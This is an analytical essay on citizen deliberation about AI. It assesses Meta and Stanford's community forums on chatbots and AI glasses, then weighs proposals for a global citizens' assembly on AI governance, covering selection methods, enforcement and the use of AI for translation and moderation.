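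Chang and colleagues make this comparison for 36 proposals in each country. They find seven significant effects in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States, or 30 out of 144. If the forum had changed nothing, about seven would still be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. Thirty is well above that, but the same people answered many overlapping questions, so the tests are not independent and one unrepresentative group could produce several false results at once. The American total of four is not far above the two expected by chance.

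The results on two proposals are more convincing than the overall count, because four separately recruited samples are unlikely to move in the same direction by chance. Relative to the control group, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States and 0.49 in Spain. Support for using past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete the history rose by 0.99 points in Spain, 0.57 in Brazil and 0.51 in the United States. The German effects were in the same direction but were not significant.

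The German results deserve more caution. Participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, which makes it harder to assume that their views would have moved in parallel without it. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, was on the proposal that chatbots should take their information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants' support rose by 0.48, but the control group's fell by 0.53, so more than half of the estimated effect came from a change among people who did not attend.

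The forum's most publicised finding was a rise in the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose by less than five points in Brazil (77.6 to 81.7 per cent), Germany (56.4 to 61.0) and the United States (49.8 to 54.4), and by 8.8 points in Spain (65.8 to 74.6). Chang and colleagues do not give the control group's answers to this question, so the published figures do not show how much of the rise the forum caused.

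### Warmer towards AI, colder towards the glasses

Participants in the 2025 wearables forum also became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent among Americans and from 77.7 to 82.3 per cent among Indians. But participants turned firmly against one possible design for AI glasses, in which the glasses always process the wearer's surroundings and automatically determine when to record. The table shows their views of this design in per cent.

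| View | United States, before | United States, after | India, before | India, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7 | 72.7 | 30.1 | 51.8 |
| In the middle | 13.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| Support | 18.2 | 16.0 | 52.5 | 39.4 |
| Don't know | 13.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Opposition rose by 18.0 points in the United States and 21.7 in India. American support was low from the start and hardly changed, so the rise in opposition there mostly reflects fewer people having no firm view. In India, support fell by 13.1 points, and a majority in favour became a majority against.

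These figures come from the tables in the lab's reports, because the text is not always reliable. The India report's text gives final support for the design as 29.4 per cent, but the four answers add up to 100 only if it is 39.4. The American report's text says that positive views of AI fell by 9.7 points between the 2023 and 2025 forums, from 54.4 to 47.2 per cent, but that is a fall of 7.2 points. The tables can be inconsistent too, as the India report gives the sample as 61.8 per cent male in one table and 61.8 per cent female in another.

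The wearables reports compare participants with the control group only before the event, although the control group answered both surveys. Neither the warmer views of AI nor the opposition to the glasses has therefore been checked against changes in the control group. As a rough guide, no control group's average in the 2023 forum moved by more than 0.58 of a point on any proposal. Average support for the self-recording glasses fell by 1.27 points in India and 0.76 in the United States, so outside events probably do not explain the whole drop, at least in India.

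Meta makes wearables, so this result is evidence against the suspicion that a company's forum simply talks people into liking its products. The Indian figures may not represent national opinion, however. The lab describes the participants as representative of the general population, but only 17.6 per cent were rural in a mostly rural country, and they deliberated in Hindi, which many Indians do not speak. They were also not especially well informed. The share who could pick the best description of AI wearables, the forum's subject, fell from 35.2 to 33.4 per cent.

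### Who sets the questions?

Malkin and Alnemr's technical paper is about deliberative projects run by large technology companies. According to the Living Library's *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, it covers who commissions these projects, what their remit is and what results from them. Meta's forums are open to objection on the first two points because the company chooses the topic and has also chosen the countries.

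Meta says it chooses topics that are significant, difficult, and broad enough to affect more than one product. It develops the briefing materials with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and other outside experts. For the industry forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. The lab publishes the results, including unwelcome ones. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* explains that Meta used the 2024 forum to bring in people from the Global South and is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data.

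These safeguards help prevent slanted answers but do much less about narrow questions. Reviewers can make the arguments for and against a proposal fairer, but participants still vote only on the proposals they are given. The 36 proposals in 2023 dealt with how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it may be edgy or remember a conversation. None dealt with who should regulate the companies that make chatbots, or whether the public should be able to overrule them. The industry forum's guiding questions, about how people should use AI agents and where they see value in them, also presuppose that companies will build the agents.

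The wearables forum went further and asked participants who should decide how people may use AI glasses. After deliberation, 74.1 per cent of Indians wanted governments to decide this for public places, compared with 38.9 per cent of Americans. Only 23.9 per cent of Americans wanted companies to decide. Although this question is about power, it covers rules for the people who wear the glasses and not rules for the company that designs them.

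The proposals about recording also centered on the wearer. The options were for the glasses to decide what to capture, ask the wearer first, or wait for the wearer's command. None would have required the consent of the people being recorded. Participants raised this issue themselves, and one objected that constant recording would "disrespect" people who may not want it. Bystanders are affected by a product they do not use, but the survey included no option to protect them directly.

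### What have the companies done with the results?

When Meta launched the forums in 2022, it presented them as a way to make decisions. It now says they "inform" its products and policies. After criticism, Meta promised to disclose more about their impact, and the lab promised to hold calls with past participants to tell them what Meta had done. Meta has since published short accounts of several forums.

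Meta's most specific claim about the forums' effects is that the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the creator tools on Horizon, its virtual-world platform. For the chatbot forum, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that the results guided features such as user notifications, informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports broad support for "a vision for personalized AI". For the wearables forum, Meta says only that product teams receive briefings afterward.

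Meta's accounts do not show that it did all this because of the forums, although it may well have. They include no internal decisions and no indication of what Meta would have done without the forums. Chatbot memory is particularly weak evidence, since a company has good commercial reasons to build a chatbot that remembers its users. A case where Meta gave way to participants who wanted something it did not would be a better test, but its accounts contain none.

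The industry forum has produced even less evidence of uptake. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, though they were more open to these if the user had to give final approval. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, responded that the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Neither the lab's announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* mentions any commitment by the six companies to change a product or explain a decision not to. The lab has promised industry-wide recommendations, but they would not be binding.

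A forum can be consequential without being binding. Dryzek asks those with authority to account for what they do, not to obey every mini-public. Meta could do this by listing each proposal that won a majority and explaining why it did or did not follow it. In 2023, more than 70 per cent of participants in every country wanted chatbots to be limited to friendly companionship, without romance. Meta does not mention this result in its account of what it did with that forum.

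## Proposals for a global citizens' assembly on AI

Meta chooses the topic and the countries for its forums, then decides what to do with the answers. Campaigners for a global citizens' assembly on AI want someone other than AI companies to choose at least the topic and the countries. The assembly's members would come from all over the world and discuss AI with each other.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, is the idea's most persistent advocate. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) appealed to traditions of participation from Swiss open-air assemblies to East African village councils. She and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, then wrote *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, published by Democracy Without Borders. They argue that AI companies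 should not set their own limits because they have a conflict of interest between profit and human welfare. As evidence that assemblies work, they cite Ireland's assemblies on marriage equality and abortion. But those led to national referendums, and no global body can call a referendum.

Dryzek helped propose the idea of a global assembly in 2011, but these other writers have applied it to AI. Dryzek and Niemeyer returned to the subject in a 2024 article in *Global Policy*, using an assembly on genome editing as their worked example. Like AI, genome editing is a technology developed in a few countries that may affect people everywhere.

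### Five designs

The campaign group Connected by Data ran interviews and workshops in mid-2024 on what form global deliberation on AI might take. Davies set out five options in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, published that September.

1. Citizens review the international AI summits and scientific reports on AI.
2. An independent global assembly meets to discuss AI.
3. Organisers hold a series of dialogues in different parts of the world.
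4. A "collective intelligence" process uses technology to gather and combine people's views.
5. Deliberative bodies that exist for other purposes take up questions about AI.

The proposals differ mainly in whether their results have an established recipient. A review of a summit has a defined subject and can be addressed to the governments that attend. An existing assembly that takes up AI can report to whoever normally receives its recommendations. An independent assembly has the most freedom to choose its questions, but it would have to find its own audience. Separate dialogues have the drawbacks of parallel national deliberation unless participants also meet across borders, and somebody has to decide how to combine the findings.

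No independent global assembly on AI appears to have met, but some existing projects come closer to the fourth design. The ninth round of Global Dialogues, a series run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, included 1,103 people in 69 countries. It covered far more countries than any of Meta's AI forums, but averaged only sixteen people in each, and the organisers say it is not a representative poll. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries. The participants did not talk to each other, and all of them were already customers.

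### Breakfast at the United Nations

Campaigners hope to attach citizen deliberation to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 organisations. It mentions ministers, companies, academics and civil society, but no forum of ordinary citizens. The United Nations asked outside groups to apply "at the level of senior representative or equivalent", whereas a citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot.

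A coalition called the Citizens' Track launched its white paper at a breakfast roundtable, an official side event, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the white paper, which asks for "docking points", places in the official process where leaders would hear and engage with the results of public deliberations. In September the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

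Even if a global citizens' assembly were successfully linked to the UN Dialogue, its influence would be limited, because the Dialogue has little power of its own. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum without binding outputs. Its conclusions do, however, feed into a high-level UN review expected in 2027. In Dryzek's terms, the campaign is building transmission from public space to a barely empowered space.

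The AI summits, a separate series that began in Britain in 2023, involve heads of government and leading companies more heavily, but they do not appear to include a standing citizen forum either. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* calls for civil society groups and academics to have a real part in setting the agenda. If organisations with paid staff and policy experts still have to ask for this, people chosen by lot are unlikely to get it soon. The next opportunities are the 2027 summit in Geneva and the second UN Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

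### The climate precedent

A global citizens' assembly has met once before, on climate change. According to De Pryck and colleagues, the core of the 2021 Global Assembly consisted of 100 randomly selected people from 49 countries. They deliberated online for 68 hours over eleven weeks about how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Facilitators ran small groups, and the supporting staff included "community hosts". Unlike participants in World Wide Views, the core members deliberated with people from other countries, and they did so for much longer than the Europolis weekend. Other people could take part in community assemblies around the world.

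Interpretation took up much of the assembly's 68 hours of meetings, because speakers had to pause while interpreters translated. The diverse members also lacked equal means to take part. Curato and colleagues, who led a team of sixteen researchers evaluating the assembly, found that translation quality varied between members and that interpreters often had no time to convey nuance, stories or context. The organisers lacked the capacity to translate some of the learning materials. English was the common language, which gave English speakers easier access to information.

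The evaluators also thought the agenda's framing might have steered members towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a warmer climate, a focus that may have suited better-off people. An assembly on AI could easily have the same problem. If its question were how to slow down the most advanced systems, members would spend their time on a danger that worries many people in rich countries. The UN Dialogue's summary, by contrast, stresses unequal access to AI and the need for computing power, data and skills in developing countries. Letting people from many regions help write the question and choose the experts would reduce this problem, though some group would still have to settle the final wording.

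The members presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference, in November 2021. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had endorsed the assembly, but this did not oblige any government to reply. The timing was also awkward because the members did not finish deliberating until December. Few people heard about the assembly. The evaluators found only 56 online news articles about it in English from May 2020 to August 2022, or about two a month. An assembly would need far more attention than that for an impressed public to press governments to follow its advice, as Vlerick hopes.

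### A hundred seats for eight billion people

If organisers drew 100 members at random from a world population of 8 billion, each member would represent 80 million people. A country of 10 million, with 1/800 of the world's population, would have a (1 − 1/800)<sup>100</sup>, or about 88 per cent, chance of getting no seat. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 2,400 seats, and a country of one million would still get no seat roughly three times in four.

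A random sample can estimate world opinion without including somebody from every country, just as a national poll doesn't need somebody from every town, although a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points on an evenly divided question. Gaps in the sample matter more if the aim is deliberation, because people who are absent cannot raise objections. A viewpoint held by one per cent of humanity, or 80 million people, would be missing from more than a third of randomly selected assemblies of 100.

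Dryzek and Niemeyer think the consensus that random selection is ideal went largely unexamined until the method's limitations became apparent. They compare it with four alternatives, judging each by how well it promotes good deliberation, how useful it is to policymakers and wider public debate, and whether people would see the forum as legitimate. The main trade-offs for an assembly on AI would be roughly these.

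| Principle | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Nobody can pack the assembly with allies | Small countries and minority views often get no seat |
| Demographic diversity | Regions, sexes, age groups and social classes can all have guaranteed places | Organisers decide which traits count, and people with the same traits may disagree |
| Diversity of viewpoints | Even a small assembly hears the main positions | Organisers must list the positions first, and numbers of supporters no longer count |
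| Developmental participation | People with little experience of politics gain skills and confidence | The members' conclusions say less about what the world thinks |
| Affectedness | People who bear the consequences have a stronger voice | AI affects almost everyone, so someone has to rank the claims |

Developmental participation is based on the old idea in democratic theory that people become more capable citizens by taking part. An assembly following this principle might favour people who are usually left out of politics, even if they hold no unusual opinion about AI.

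Dryzek and Niemeyer propose combining methods, which seems sensible here too. An assembly could draw most members by lot within regional quotas, then add people whose work or safety depends heavily on AI. But each adjustment restores some of the organisers' discretion that a lottery removes. The right mixture depends on the assembly's purpose. Governments need a large random sample if they want to know how informed opinion is distributed across the world, but including every major viewpoint matters more if they want recommendations that have survived serious criticism.

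### Who would have to listen?

In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), who are sympathetic to citizens' assemblies, object that no global authority can enforce a global assembly's conclusions. They prefer local and regional assemblies, as well as assemblies on EU policy, where public bodies can act. The objection is serious, but a city or region has little influence over a company on another continent that trains a model and releases it everywhere.

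In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore addresses the problem of enforcement by comparing a global "constitution" for AI with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but campaigners cite it and governments that violate it damage their reputations. She adds that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on computing power.

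The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that the declaration got its standing from the governments that adopted it in the UN General Assembly. A text by 100 people chosen by lot would lack that support unless governments adopted it too. The penalties have a similar problem, because only the states and companies whose cooperation is in doubt could withhold chips or research partnerships.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, better explains why powerful actors might want an assembly. It likens the race to build advanced AI to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

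For example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If one rival thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which is better than racing only if *p* is above three quarters. Anything that makes each rival more confident that the other will slow down can therefore change what both do, even without a world authority to compel them.

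Landemore and Tang say that this confidence requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators hired by the AI companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

However, members of the public can't inspect an AI system themselves, so they would depend on the same kind of expert evaluators. They could add an independent judgement about which risks are acceptable and whether the evaluators had done their job. The argument also fails if a government would rather lead the race alone than share a slowdown, because the trust a witness provides would not change that preference. It's hard to rule out that the US or Chinese government has this preference.

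Landemore's August essay names the UN as the natural convener of the assembly, which would give it official standing. But the UN is an organisation of national governments, and the later essay calls for independence from them. Organisers would probably need a government's consent to recruit freely in a country such as China. States are more likely to heed an assembly they control closely, but their critics have less reason to trust it.

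Landemore and Wilson reply to doubts about an assembly's mandate by arguing that the alternative is to let companies with a financial stake decide. This is a fair answer to anyone who would leave the decisions to the companies, but it doesn't show that the people who were not selected have authorised those who were, which is the problem Olsen and Trenz raised about Europolis. An advisory role reduces this problem because the assembly then needs a right to be heard and answered rather than a right to rule.

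An assembly would work better if it were confined to questions that suit it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking citizens to set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks concern public norms more than technical knowledge, and neither requires 100 people to agree during a crisis.

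A company could go further than the UN and give an assembly actual power. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that OpenAI replace its appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from around the world, or add one to the board. This would not need a treaty, but the company would have to give up control voluntarily, and it might later be able to take that control back.

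### AI as moderator, translator and editor

Landemore thinks a full global process may be too slow for the pace of AI development, so she proposes three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and AI models would combine the answers into a draft within months. Next, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly with the power to ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

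The plan would let more people take part. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that AI synthesis can overcome the small size of mini-publics, and reports that AI tools processed contributions from over 100,000 people for Britain's 2023 AI summit. Even if that figure is right, it describes a consultation, in which people send in separate answers without having to defend them to anyone. More respondents also do not make the sample representative.

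Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. Those corrections happened because excluded people won rights within states that already had working institutions. Under her plan, the later assemblies would have to make the corrections, so skipping them would remove most of the plan's democratic justification. These assemblies would also start with a text written by companies' models, and amending a draft is easier than noticing what it omits.

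Landemore also concedes that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. A model that summarises the world's opinions could therefore skew them towards its own biases. Landemore suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of their disagreements, and reporting results by region so that averaging doesn't hide real differences. But a few companies would still control all the models, and models with similar biases might produce little disagreement.

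Translation is a more promising use. Live machine translation could have given members of the 2021 assembly more time to talk and made it less dependent on English, and Curato and colleagues recommended exploring digital tools for this. At the time, translation software worked much better for languages with plenty of digital text than for most others, so it could have worsened the language inequality it was meant to reduce. Human interpreters can also explain the background to a remark, or speak up when a disadvantaged member is being overlooked. Organisers could use software for documents and for speech in the best-supported languages, have people check the translations, and keep human interpreters for everyone else.

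Automated moderation carries a greater risk of steering participants, and some members of Meta's wearables forum suspected that Stanford's platform was doing this. Software that only allocates speaking time is less able to influence opinion than software that summarises arguments or drafts recommendations. For summaries and drafts, an assembly could give the same transcripts to several models and to human note-takers, publish each version, and let members reject any summary that misrepresents what they said.
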